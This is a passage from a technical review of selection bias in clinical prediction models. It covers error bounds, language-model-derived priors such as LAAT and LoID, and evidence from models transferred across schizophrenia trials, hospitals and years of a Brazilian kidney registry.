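The researchers tested the bound on data from 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US research programme, by simulating selection for 30 prediction tasks. They measured error by log loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities and equals 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. The bound was at or above the true error in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for the estimate from ordinary weighting. This comparison favours the bound, because weighting is meant to estimate the true error, not exceed it. Weighting was closer on average, with estimates 0.01 too low, while the bound was 0.06 too high. A hospital deciding whether a model is safe may still prefer an estimate that is too high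 to one that is too low.

The bound also came close to the true error for two models trained on records from a Boston hospital and tested on All of Us. However, *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* points out that All of Us participants are volunteers, so they do not perfectly represent the US population. A more basic limit is that the method assumes the outcome itself does not affect selection. If illness directly kept young people out of the data, the bound could be too low.

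Another option is to withhold predictions for patients unlike those in the study. Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, train one network to identify patients who resemble the study population and another to predict their risk. They report that this outperformed existing corrections on synthetic and partly synthetic data. Training the first network requires the features of people who were left out. A hospital has these for patients who dropped out of a study but not for people who never came. The method would also miss the problem in the 1,000-patient example, because 85% of people under 50 entered the data and a new patient of that age would therefore resemble the study population.

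Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, allow selection to depend on the outcome, up to a limit called Γ (gamma). Among patients with the same features, the chance of entry given the outcome must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the average chance. Ill patients under 50 had a 0.25 chance of entry when the average for their age was 0.85, so Γ would have to be at least 3.4. If no ill patients entered, no value of Γ would be large enough.

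Their method trains a model to perform as well as possible under the worst selection that Γ allows. In tests on intensive-care stays and health surveys, they found that it balanced accuracy on the selected data and on the target population better than methods that also limit selection on features. When the model predicts whether a patient has a disease, the method should move predicted risks towards 50%. But because the same Γ applies to every patient, a flexible model would never reverse the order of two patients' predicted risks, so the method cannot correct a ranking that selection has distorted.

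A hospital cannot estimate Γ from the selected data and would have to choose it by judgment, but it can calculate how large Γ must be to change a decision. In the selected data, the risk for patients under 50 is 5.9%, and a Γ of 2 allows a true risk from 3% to 12%. If doctors treat patients whose risk exceeds 10%, a Γ of 1.7 is enough to put the decision in doubt.

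## Corrections based on medical knowledge from language models

Weighting and matching depend on knowing how patients entered the data, and neither works once a whole group is missing. Developers can instead use medical knowledge about the features. For example, a developer who knows that blood glucose matters more than age in diabetes can build this into a classifier even if the training table contains no young diabetics. Large language models learn from text that includes medical writing, so developers can use them to get rough knowledge of this kind for dozens of features with little effort.

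### Attribution-aligned training

Vukadin and colleagues ran their deletion experiments to test such a method, which they call LAAT (large language model attribution aligned training). It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and of each feature, but sees no patients. It gives every feature a whole-number score from −10 to 10. A positive score means that higher values make the outcome more likely.
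2. The researchers repeat this five times and average the scores.
3. They train a small classifier, either logistic regression or a neural network, and penalise it for using the features in different proportions from the scores.

The loss for one patient is

prediction loss + γ × mean squared difference between g/‖g‖ and s/‖s‖.

The prediction loss is the usual log loss, and s is the list of scores. The input gradient g lists how fast the predicted risk changes as each feature increases. Dividing g and s by their norms leaves only the proportions between features. The researchers set γ to 100.

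Suppose a logistic regression has two features with weights of 3 and 4, and the language model scored them 8 and 0. In logistic regression, the input gradient is proportional to the weights for every patient. Dividing the weights and the scores by their lengths, 5 and 8, gives (0.6, 0.8) for the regression and (1, 0) for the scores. The squared differences are 0.16 and 0.64, with a mean of 0.40, so the penalty is 40. By comparison, predicting a 50% risk for every patient gives a prediction loss of only 0.69. Training will therefore turn the weights towards the scores almost regardless of the patient data.

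The penalty is weaker in tables with many features because it is an average over features. In a table with two features, weights that point 7 degrees away from the scores get a penalty of 0.69, while in the cdc-diabetes table, which has 21 features, they can point 22 degrees away for the same penalty.

Rough scores can be enough to correct a ranking. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.74 because selection made it give age slightly more weight than the blood test. With scores of 4 for age and 8 for the test, younger patients with a positive test would again rank above older patients with a negative one, and the AUROC would return to 0.80, the maximum possible with these two features.

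The predicted risks would still be wrong, because the penalty does not depend on the overall size of the weights or the baseline risk, so the selected patients determine both. In this example, the predictions would average about 25% across the population, although 30% of the population is ill.

### Results on the biased datasets

FeatLLM, an older method that Vukadin and colleagues used for comparison, also uses a language model but shows it records from some of the training patients. The language model writes rules and the code that applies them to each row. The resulting yes-or-no features go into an ensemble of simple classifiers.

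The table gives AUROCs on the fixed test sets after the deletions. The LAAT columns are for logistic regression, with scores from three language models.

| Dataset | Best ordinary classifier | Better of two FeatLLM versions | LAAT, Llama 3.3 | LAAT, Gemini 2.0 Flash | LAAT, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bodyfat | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.845 | 0.834 | 0.843 |
| breast-ljub | 0.558 | 0.678 | 0.711 | 0.711 | 0.705 |
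| cdc-diabetes | 0.624 | 0.761 | 0.725 | 0.790 | 0.756 |
| contraceptive | 0.573 | 0.548 | 0.639 | 0.666 | 0.629 |
| diabetes | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.788 | 0.784 | 0.786 |
| indian-liver | 0.604 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.714 | 0.693 |
| myocardial | 0.585 | 0.625 | 0.638 | 0.662 | 0.644 |

LAAT beat the best ordinary classifier on six of the seven tables, whichever language model supplied the scores. The gains were largest where the deletions had hurt performance most, and small on diabetes, where most classifiers had still performed well. The choice of language model mattered on cdc-diabetes, where Gemini's scores led to an AUROC 0.065 higher than Llama's, while repeated runs differed by only a few thousandths.

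On the bodyfat dataset, LAAT's logistic regression varied far more between runs (a spread of 0.16 to 0.18) than ordinary logistic regression did (0.04), probably because at least one run went badly wrong. The neural network version did not have this problem and scored between 0.895 and 0.910.

FeatLLM usually did worse than LAAT, most clearly on the contraceptive dataset. Vukadin and colleagues suspect that yes-or-no features discard useful detail and that patient examples make the prompt too long. On average, LAAT also used 79% less input text and 60% less output text than FeatLLM.

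### How much the training patients contribute

LAAT may succeed on biased data because the scores correct what the classifier learns from the patients, or because they simply replace it. The few-shot experiments on unaltered data help to distinguish these explanations. The table shows results for logistic regression with Gemini's scores when trained on one or ten patients per class, and when trained on the biased tables.

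| Dataset | One per class, unaltered | Ten per class, unaltered | Biased table |
|---|---|---|---|
| bodyfat | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.834 |
| breast-ljub | 0.739 | 0.742 | 0.711 |
| cdc-diabetes | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.790 |
| contraceptive | 0.616 | 0.649 | 0.666 |
| diabetes | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| indian-liver | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.714 |
| myocardial | 0.583 | 0.672 | 0.662 |

When trained on two patients, LAAT scored 0.789 on the diabetes table, while ordinary logistic regression scored 0.539. Two patients provide little information about eight features, so nearly all of LAAT's performance here must come from the language model. Increasing the training set to 20 patients raised LAAT's score by less than 0.01 on four of the seven tables. The largest gain was on the myocardial table, which has 91 features and therefore the weakest penalty.

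LAAT's performance on the contraceptive dataset also depended little on which patients were sampled. With GPT-4o mini's scores, its AUROC varied by only 0.002 between random samples of ten patients per class, compared with 0.039 for ordinary logistic regression.

A classifier made from the scores alone would show whether the labelled patients add anything. It would multiply each standardised feature by its score and add the results, without training on any labelled patients. Vukadin and colleagues do not report such a classifier, but they did vary γ. Performance with GPT-4o mini's scores peaked when γ was about 100 and fell substantially once γ passed 250. A very large γ should make logistic regression rank patients as the scores alone would, so this fall suggests that the labelled patients do add something. It could also mean that a very large penalty makes training unstable.

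If the scores alone did as well as LAAT on the biased tables, a hospital could still use them, but it would be wrong to say that LAAT learns robustly from a biased sample of patients. LAAT would be ranking people by general medical knowledge and using the hospital's data only to set the level of risk, which is one of the things selection distorts.

### Random errors and shared errors

Vukadin and colleagues tested how accurate the scores need to be by mixing them with random ones:

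noisy score = (1 − ε) × score + ε × random whole number from −10 to 10.

Averaged over the few-shot experiments, LAAT beat the same classifiers without it up to a noise ratio ε of 0.6, where the random part outweighs the original score. This robustness may not carry over to biased data, because the test used small samples of unaltered data, on which the ordinary classifiers were weak. With one patient per class, ordinary logistic regression averaged only about 0.55 across the ten tables. On the biased diabetes table it scored 0.758, and LAAT's lead was only about 0.03, so a much smaller amount of noise might eliminate it.

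Random noise is also less harmful than systematic error, because mistakes on different features partly cancel out. A language model's mistakes may be systematic. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) compared regression weights suggested by language models with weights fitted to the full data. The errors were strongly correlated (0.92 to 0.99) when a question was repeated, rephrased or put to another company's model, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. In the LAAT experiments, averaging helped up to about four or five answers, so some of the error there was random. Averaging more answers would still not remove a misconception that they all share.

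Much of the shared error arose because the language models described each feature's effect on its own, while a regression weight describes its effect with the other features held fixed. LAAT's prompt could easily lead to the same mistake, because it has the model judge whether an increase in a feature makes the outcome more likely. If a table contains both weight and waist size, each may get a high score for largely the same information, which the classifier would then count twice.

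### Biased examples in a prompt

LAAT's prompt contains no patient records, so bias in the table cannot affect the scores. Methods that put patient records in the prompt lack this protection. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that read 20 to 100 example rows and generate new ones to enlarge a small table. The researchers altered some of the examples to change the link between a group and the outcome, then had four open models generate 5,000 rows in each setting. The tables they used included ones on diabetes and thyroid disease.

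They describe the result as a mixture:

generated table ≈ (1 − α) × the model's own expectations + α × the pattern in the examples,

where α measures how strongly the model follows the prompt. Even mild bias in the examples distorted the generated tables. It could also make a classifier trained on those tables less fair to the targeted group, while the usual measures of performance stayed high. Cleaning the examples or adding instructions to the prompt reduced the disparities, but no single defence worked consistently on every measure of fairness.

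A hospital with no young diabetics in its records could have a language model generate some, using its existing patients as examples. This evidence suggests that the generated patients could repeat the link between age and diabetes that the hospital wants to remove. FeatLLM also gives the language model training patients, but asks it for a few general rules instead of new patients. Its AUROC on cdc-diabetes with GPT-4o mini was 0.761 after the deletions, no worse than the 0.734 it reached with ten unaltered patients per class. The risk may therefore depend on what the language model has to produce, since writing rules may let it use more medical knowledge than imitating rows does.

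### Newer tests on clinical tables

The language models used for the LAAT results date from early 2025 or before. Most other work in this area uses Bayesian regression, in which the language model supplies a prior for each weight, consisting of a best guess and a range of uncertainty. The patient data then shifts the weight away from that guess, and the data has more influence when there are more patients.

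Language models estimate the direction of an effect better than its size, but they sometimes get the direction wrong too. *TabLLM* (2022), an early study of language models as classifiers, found some wrong directions when it compared a model's predictions with health insurance claims. An open wound of the forehead slightly lowered the model's predicted probability of the outcome, but patients with that diagnosis were 1.8 times as likely to have the outcome. In a heart disease example in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025), every suggested direction agreed with the data, but some of the suggested ranges were far too narrow. *How many patients could we save with LLM priors?* (2025) uses priors from language models to model side effects in clinical trials across several hospitals, and reports better predictions than with priors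 from earlier trials.

*What LLMs Know but Don't Say* (Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoID, a method for estimating a feature's weight without asking a language model for numbers. LoID gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "The impact of age on risk of stroke is", and reads off the probabilities that the next word is "positive" or "negative". If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the log odds are log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. LoID uses the average log odds over ten phrasings as its best guess for the weight, and the spread as the uncertainty.

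The restricted training data cover only part of one feature's range, such as people aged 32 or under for stroke. These are the AUROCs in the whole population for the medical tables:

| Table | Restricted training data | With a generic prior centred on zero | With LoID's prior | Representative training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.608 | 0.618 | 0.694 | 0.842 |
| Heart failure | 0.746 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.849 |
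| Cervical cancer | 0.440 | 0.448 | 0.681 | 0.870 |
| Kidney disease | 0.822 | 0.715 | 0.901 | 0.993 |
| Diabetes | 0.883 | 0.853 | 0.906 | 0.963 |
| Head and neck cancer | 0.542 | 0.567 | 0.696 | 0.998 |

LoID's prior helped on every table but recovered only 7% to 56% of the loss from restricted training data, so training on representative patients still helped much more than adding the language model's knowledge. LoID's prior also outperformed the generic prior, which shows that this knowledge helped beyond the regularization that any prior provides.

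These gains depend heavily on details of the prompt. On stroke, the AUROC fell from 0.69 with ten phrasings to 0.39 with fifteen. The researchers chose ten by looking at results on four tables, including stroke and heart failure, so the scores for those two are probably too high. A newer version of the language model did worse because it was more confident, including when it was wrong.

Langseth and colleagues used later language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. For heart disease, they trained on a cohort from Cleveland and tested on patients from Hungary and Switzerland. The priors lowered the log loss by 11% to 12% on average but hardly changed the AUROC, which means they improved the predicted probabilities without improving the ranking of patients. For diabetes, they trained on women aged 29 or younger and tested on older women, and the AUROC rose by about 0.01.

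The researchers also tested whether the content of the priors mattered by assigning the numbers to the wrong features or flipping their signs at random. The real priors did significantly better in 20 of 24 comparisons across four tables. However, the researchers' prompts contained hints, such as that glucose is the strongest predictor of diabetes, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the language models. On both medical tables, the priors helped at least as much with new patients from the training population as with patients from the different population, so they seem to have made up for a shortage of training patients rather than for the difference between populations.

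Zou and Liu tested even newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, mostly on tables outside medicine. With 20 training rows, the priors clearly improved predictions on 6 of 18 external problems and clearly worsened them on 4. On a breast cancer table, Claude's prior lowered the log loss from 0.279 to 0.247, while Gemini's raised it by 16%. Claude's gain had disappeared by the time the training set reached 80 patients. These experiments did not test selection on feature and outcome, and the LAAT experiments remain the most direct evidence on it.

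### Choosing how far to trust the prior

A prior that may be wrong needs an adjustable strength. Langseth and colleagues chose the strength by cross-validation, which protected them from the worst priors. But on selected data, cross-validation rewards models for relying on the false link. In the cdc-diabetes table after the deletions, any prior that discouraged a model from relying on sex would look harmful.

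Large tables have a related problem. On a census table with 27,000 training rows, cross-validation reduced the prior's influence almost to nothing. Langseth and colleagues point out that the prior may have contained nothing useful, or that its benefit may not have shown up in data from the training population.

LAAT avoids this problem by fixing γ at 100 regardless of the data, which is probably why it worked so well on cdc-diabetes. But if its scores are wrong for a hospital's patients, perhaps because a drug has changed who falls ill, even a large, representative dataset would correct the classifier only slightly. A developer cannot tell from data with selection bias whether the data or the medical knowledge is wrong, and so has to decide in advance which to trust.

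In the head and neck cancer table, marijuana users made up a smaller share of the patients whose cancer returned (12%) than of the others (about 26%). Rezaeimanesh and colleagues regard this apparent protection as an accident of a small sample and suggest that a language model's prior would correct it. But marijuana users may have been younger or had tumours that are easier to treat. In that case the link would be useful for prediction even if marijuana itself gave no protection, and a prior based on marijuana's medical reputation would make the classifier worse.

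### Familiar tables and prejudiced priors

All the tables in the LAAT experiments are public, and some have appeared in many tutorials. A language model that scores glucose highly may be drawing on medical knowledge or on published analyses of the same 768 patients. In the second case, the scores would contain information about the fixed test set, an advantage no hospital would have with its own records.

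Two tests avoid the problem of memorised rows. The head and neck cancer table is private, and LoID's prior still raised the AUROC from 0.542 to 0.696. However, the AUROC of 0.998 with representative training data is suspiciously high for predicting whether cancer will return, and might mean that one of the features reveals the outcome. Zou and Liu used house sales in New York from May and June 2026, after their language model's training had ended, and the prior reduced the typical prediction error by 5.8% with 20 training rows. Memorised rows therefore cannot explain every gain, but these results do not show how much they contributed to LAAT's gains.

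Zou and Liu also hid the feature names. The language models then returned guesses at or near zero, which shows that the useful information came from the names. LAAT likewise needs features that a developer can describe in words, so it cannot help with anonymised columns.

Prejudice is harder to detect than memorisation. Medical writing comes from the same unequal system of trials and care as the training tables. If doctors have long overlooked heart attacks in women, both a hospital's records and the literature may understate women's risk, and a language model's score for sex could reinforce this error. Zou and Liu warn that automatic checks would miss it, because a prior passes when it agrees with the data. They advise against using such priors without expert review wherever a feature's weight affects fairness.

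LAAT at least makes that review practical. Its prior for the diabetes table has eight scores, one per feature, each with written reasoning, and Vukadin and colleagues suggest letting experts adjust the scores before training. A doctor could question a score of −8 for being female much more easily than the weights inside a neural network. The deletion experiments did not include such a review.

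## Evidence from models applied to new trials, hospitals and years

Researchers created most of the false links described so far by deleting patients or adding features. Clinical models also tend to do worse on new patients when the data is unaltered, but it is harder to tell how much of the decline comes from selection.

### Five schizophrenia trials

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues predicted which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks of a drug trial. They used data from five trials, all funded by one drug company, at 194 sites on four continents. Two trials enrolled adults with chronic illness, and the others enrolled adults in a first episode, older adults and teenagers. The main model was an elastic net, a regression that combines the ridge and lasso penalties. It used 217 features,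 including symptom ratings, psychiatric history and blood tests.

The researchers scored models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on patients in remission and its accuracy on the other patients. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5.

| Test patients | Average | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
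| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Two-thirds of the fall, from 0.72 to 0.60, happened within the trials and so reflects overfitting. The remaining 0.06 came from moving to another trial. Random forests and other definitions of improvement gave the same pattern.

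Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The trials may have enrolled different kinds of patients, for instance at different stages of illness. Their data may have covered too few patients or lacked useful features, such as social circumstances. Outcomes may also depend on how each trial recruited, excluded and treated patients.

Differences in patients, recruitment and exclusions are forms of selection. Differences in treatment and missing features are not, but missing features can make selection more harmful, as in the earlier example of a trial that excluded frail patients. The researchers found little sign that models transferred even between the most similar trials, which is evidence against differences in patients being the main cause of the poor transfer. The three pairs of trials where models beat chance were all pairs of adult trials, but this pattern was not consistent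 across other outcome definitions.

### Was the number of features to blame?

In *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning*, Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argue that 217 features were too many for the 1,032 to 1,414 patients in the larger training sets. They obtained 18 placebo-controlled trials from the same archive, including the original five, and drew training and test patients at random from the whole pool, so differences between trials could not explain a poor score.

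They started with 33 features: 30 symptom ratings, age, sex, and whether the patient received a drug or a placebo. The elastic net had a balanced accuracy of 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, to match the original total of 217 features, it fell to 0.54. A random forest's balanced accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.53 when they added 104 such columns. Adding useless features was therefore enough to reproduce the score that Chekroud and colleagues had found in new trials.

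In the reply, Hieronymus and colleagues also tested transfer directly. They combined five kinds of model, trained them on 17 of the 18 trials and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each trial in turn. In 16 of the 18 cases, the score fell within the 95% range expected for patients drawn at random from the pool, and about one case should fall outside by chance. However, 11 of the trials had fewer than 250 patients with a known outcome, so the ranges were wide and a moderate loss could still have fallen within them. On three further trials without a placebo group, the combined model scored 0.68, compared with 0.63 on patients from the pool.

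The researchers acknowledge that differences between trials could still have had an effect. The scores are too low for clinical use, and the models may partly have learned that patients who start close to the cut-off for remission are more likely to reach it.

Their data also point to another kind of selection, after enrolment. Four-week ratings were available for 72% of patients on a drug but only 61% of those on placebo. Among patients with ratings, 36.4% of those on a drug and 31.1% of those on placebo were in remission, an odds ratio of 1.27 in favour of the drugs. If nobody who left early had reached remission, the odds ratio among all enrolled patients would be 1.52. That assumption is extreme, but people do leave trials because they are not getting better. A model trained on those who stayed could therefore understate the benefit of treatment, and testing it in another trial with the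 same pattern of dropout would not reveal the error.

### Other transfers between trials

Coutts, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, transferred models between two trials with very different patients. One included 594 people with established schizophrenia, with an average age of 41 and a remission rate of 30.5% after three months. The other included 323 Europeans in a first episode of psychosis, with an average age of 26 and a remission rate of 67.8%.

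| Model trained on | Balanced accuracy in the same trial | In the other trial |
|---|---|---|
| Established schizophrenia | 0.690 | 0.635 |
| First episode | 0.624 | 0.657 |

The first model lost some accuracy, while the second did slightly better in the trial it was not trained on. Predicted probabilities transferred less well. The first model's calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and observed risk, rose from 0.16 to 0.23. It also overestimated the chance that first-episode patients would stay ill, which is unsurprising because they recovered much more often.

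Whether a model transferred also depended on the outcome it predicted. Models that predicted a 25% reduction in symptoms did not transfer. Remission is easier to predict because it means having mild symptoms at follow-up, and patients who start with milder symptoms are closer to remission in any trial. When Coutts and colleagues split the patients with established illness into four groups by initial severity, the first model scored only 0.50 to 0.62 within each group. It did best in the two middle groups, which the researchers take as evidence that it used more than initial severity.

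In *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19 using machine learning and non-machine learning*, a model's composite score fell from 0.57 to 0.48 between two international trials, but stayed above chance. The trials differed in where they recruited and in how many participants had received a vaccine (20% and 2%), so both selection and earlier treatment could have contributed to the drop. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis*, a review, found four studies that tested psychosis models on outside data, and all four models did worse there. One lost only 2.3% in accuracy, while another's balanced accuracy fell from 78.9% to 59.3%.

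### Moving models between hospitals

Some models perform as well at new hospitals as at the ones they were trained on. Before the researchers altered the data, the intensive-care model trained on three US regions did as well in the fourth as a local model. In *Disease classification via interpretable machine learning based on multi-center routine coagulation test*, classifiers trained on blood tests from eight hospitals did slightly better at two other hospitals than in cross-validation. However, the researchers used equal numbers of ill and healthy patients in both the training and test sets, which removed any difference in how common the diseases were. The ten hospitals may also have selected patients for blood tests in similar ways.

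Instead of moving a fitted model to a new hospital, researchers can use a pretrained tabular model that takes labelled patient records from that hospital as input. Pham, Nguyen Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction*, using two large sets of US intensive-care records, the records of another hospital system and 12 smaller clinical tables. It worked best with about 1,000 labelled patients. Neural networks trained for the task did better when there were more than about 10,000 labelled patients.

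These models cannot take a whole hospital's records as input at once, so some versions first retrieve the labelled patients most similar to the new one. Pham and colleagues found that this works poorly when a table has hundreds of mostly irrelevant features, because patients with similar records may have different risks. Their method, AWARE, trains a small network to give more weight to the features that matter for the outcome.

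One measure of AWARE's benefit was PR-AUC, which summarises what share of the patients flagged by a model are truly ill, across all cut-offs. Guessing gives a score equal to the share of patients who are ill. For a rare antibiotic-resistant infection, AWARE raised one model's PR-AUC from 0.141 to 0.232 and its AUROC from 0.760 to 0.782. TabPFN without retrieval had an AUROC of 0.719.

In their main experiments, Pham and colleagues split each set of records into training and test patients, so each model was tested on the same source it had learned from. They describe their results as generalising across institutions, but the results show only that the approach works in several hospital systems, not that a model developed in one would work in another. Learning from local patients also does not correct for local selection, which affects the labelled and test patients alike.

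Differences in measurement can prevent a model from being transferred. In *FoMoH*, Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) could not test one Stanford model on records from Columbia University's medical center because the two sources represented units of measurement differently. That model reads sequences of medical events, but tables have the same problem. If one hospital records glucose in milligrams per decilitre and another in millimoles per litre, a classifier trained on the first hospital's data could run without warning and rate the second hospital's patients as much healthier than they are.

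### Nineteen years of Brazilian kidney patients

In *Beyond Single-Objective Accuracy*, Campos, Rocha and colleagues tested models on later years rather than on other hospitals. Their registry covers 67,267 Brazilian kidney patients and about 9.6 million medical events from 1997 to 2015. Each row of the data describes one patient in one year, with counts of up to 500 kinds of event, and the label records whether the patient died that year. For each test year from 2007 to 2015, they trained models only on earlier years.

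The models included LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, and TabICL, another pretrained tabular model. The first three columns of scores below give PR-AUC in different periods, averaged over several choices of training years. The last two columns give calibration error, where lower is better, and survival ranking for models trained on ten years of data. The survival ranking score is similar to AUROC but measures how well a model predicts who dies first over two years, and guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error covers all the test years, but survival ranking leaves out 2014 and 2015 because the records were too incomplete to estimate it.

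| Model | Stable years | 2012 | 2015 | Calibration error | Survival ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.198 | 0.208 | 0.138 | 0.180 | 0.445 |
| LightGBM | 0.179 | 0.184 | 0.101 | 0.177 | 0.425 |
| Random forest | 0.159 | 0.169 | 0.084 | 0.089 | 0.377 |
| TabPFN | 0.196 | 0.209 | 0.131 | 0.215 | 0.420 |
| TabICL | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.129 | 0.263 | 0.542 |

TabICL led in stable years, TabPFN led narrowly in 2012, and XGBoost led in 2015. These three models never differ by more than 0.013, so the changes in order could be due to chance. The ranking depends more on the metric than on the year. The random forest had the lowest PR-AUC in every period but by far the best calibration, while TabICL had the worst calibration but the highest survival ranking score.

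A version of TabPFN designed for data that change over time also takes the calendar year of each row as input. With ten years of training data, it had an average PR-AUC of 0.249, compared with 0.173 for the next best model, LightGBM. Its survival ranking is unclear because the paper gives an average of 0.433 in one place but yearly values between 0.511 and 0.628 in another. The yearly values average 0.56, which would put it ahead of TabICL.

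Two of the apparent failures have simpler explanations than a loss of robustness. The researchers trained on equal numbers of patients who died and patients who survived, but tested on the actual proportions. This selects patients only by outcome. If 10% of patients die, balancing the training data multiplies the predicted odds of death by nine, so a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a predicted risk of 50%. Unless the researchers corrected for this, it would account for much of the poor calibration.

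The fall in PR-AUC in 2015 is also hard to interpret, because the recorded death rate dropped from about 10% to 4.2%, which lowers the score from random guessing. XGBoost scored about twice as high as guessing in stable years and more than three times as high in 2015, so its lower PR-AUC does not show that it had become worse at ranking patients.

Campos and colleagues found a specific association that failed. Billing changes in 2012 altered how often the registry recorded certain drugs, and the 2015 records were cut short, so many events were missing. When the researchers erased all 11 medication features from the 2015 test patients' rows, all five models in the table improved. TabPFN's F1 score rose from 0.141 to 0.201, and XGBoost's from 0.149 to 0.181. The models had evidently learned to rely on drug records whose meaning had since changed. The new version of TabPFN got slightly worse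 when the researchers erased these features for half the patients, which suggests that it relied on them differently.

This failure resembles those in the simulations, but a change in record-keeping caused it. The models would have failed even if the kidney patients in the registry, their illnesses and their treatments had stayed the same.

### Separating a change in patients from a change in risk

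Two benchmarks from 2023 tried to sort such shifts by type. A shift can change P(x), the mix of patient features, or P(Y | x), the risk for patients with given features. Either change can alter P(Y), the overall frequency of the outcome.

For TableShift, Gardner and colleagues measured all three changes in each of 15 tasks and compared them with the loss of accuracy. These are the losses of the best boosted-tree model in the medical tasks:

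| Outcome | Feature that separates training patients from new ones | Loss of accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care patients | Type of insurance | 6.30 |
| Sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.05 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients | Source of admission | 5.94 |
| High blood lead in children | Poverty | 5.12 |
| Diabetes | Race | 4.48 |
| High blood pressure | Body mass index | 4.36 |
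| Length of intensive-care stay | Type of insurance | 3.39 |

These figures cannot show how often models lose accuracy, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant loss.

Across all 15 tasks, the loss correlated most strongly with the change in outcome frequency, at about 0.7. It had no clear relationship with the change in the mix of features or the change in risk. A tentative further analysis suggested that the remaining loss was related more to the mix of patients than to changes in risk.

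This does not show which kind dominates in medicine. The four tasks with the largest changes in outcome frequency concern school exercises, colleges, home loans and public health insurance, and none involves a diagnosis. Accuracy also depends directly on outcome frequency, since a model that classifies everyone as healthy is less accurate where more people are ill.

The second benchmark, WhyShift, comes from *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* by Jiashuo Liu, Tianyu Wang, Peng Cui and Hongseok Namkoong. It divides a loss of performance into a part due to a changed mix of features and a part due to changed risks. As an invented example, suppose a model is 90% accurate for patients under 50 and 70% accurate for older ones. The original hospital has equal numbers of each, so overall accuracy there is 80%. At a new hospital where only 20% of patients are under 50, the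 same accuracy within each age group would give 74% overall. If the model scores 68%, then 6 of the 12 points lost are due to the older mix of patients, and the other 6 are due to something that changed within the age groups.

In WhyShift's five datasets, changed risks were the more common problem. But the datasets cover subjects such as income, taxi journeys and road accidents, so they are limited evidence about diagnosis. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024) extended this work to 7,650 shifts between places, using census data on income, moving house and public insurance. It notes that most methods address changes in the mix of features, which are the main kind of shift in images and text. It also notes that when risks change, the original data may reveal little about the new population. The kidney registry is a medical example, although Campos and colleagues caution that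 their labels for the 2012 and 2015 shifts do not formally identify what changed.

The division also depends on which features the table contains. Suppose two hospitals treat patients of the same ages, but one has more frail patients. If the table includes frailty, the analysis will attribute the difference to the mix of features. Without that column, it will find that older patients' risk differs between the hospitals. Selection alone can therefore produce a change in risk.

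### Why a loss of accuracy does not identify its cause

Real shifts usually combine selection with differences in treatment, measurement and disease frequency. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for people under 50, which is correct in the town where its developers trained it. In a second town, the hospital's records show a risk of about 6%. Each of these invented explanations fits, for a town with 500 people under 50:

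| What differs in the second town | Ill / healthy in the records | True risk in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of the ill never reach the hospital | 25 / 400 | 20% |
| Doctors test 30% of the ill and record the rest as healthy | 30 / 470 | 20% |
| A preventive drug is in wide use | 30 / 470 | 6% |
| The disease is rarer in young people there | 30 / 470 | 6% |

The model seems to overestimate risk in all four cases. But in the first two, its prediction is right for the town and the hospital's records are misleading, so retraining on those records would make the model worse for the town's residents. In the last two, retraining would be the right response. The model's accuracy at the second hospital does not distinguish between the four cases.

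A model affected by selection bias can also transfer successfully, because both hospitals may miss the same patients. Enrolment gaps are similar across US trials, so a false association could pass many external tests.

To isolate the effect of selection, researchers need to change which patients enter the data while keeping the hospital, treatments and measurements the same. Ueland and colleagues did this for shoulder injuries by comparing patients with and without a required scan in one hospital's records. Researchers could test classifiers similarly by training one model under each selection rule and testing both on the same broad group of patients.
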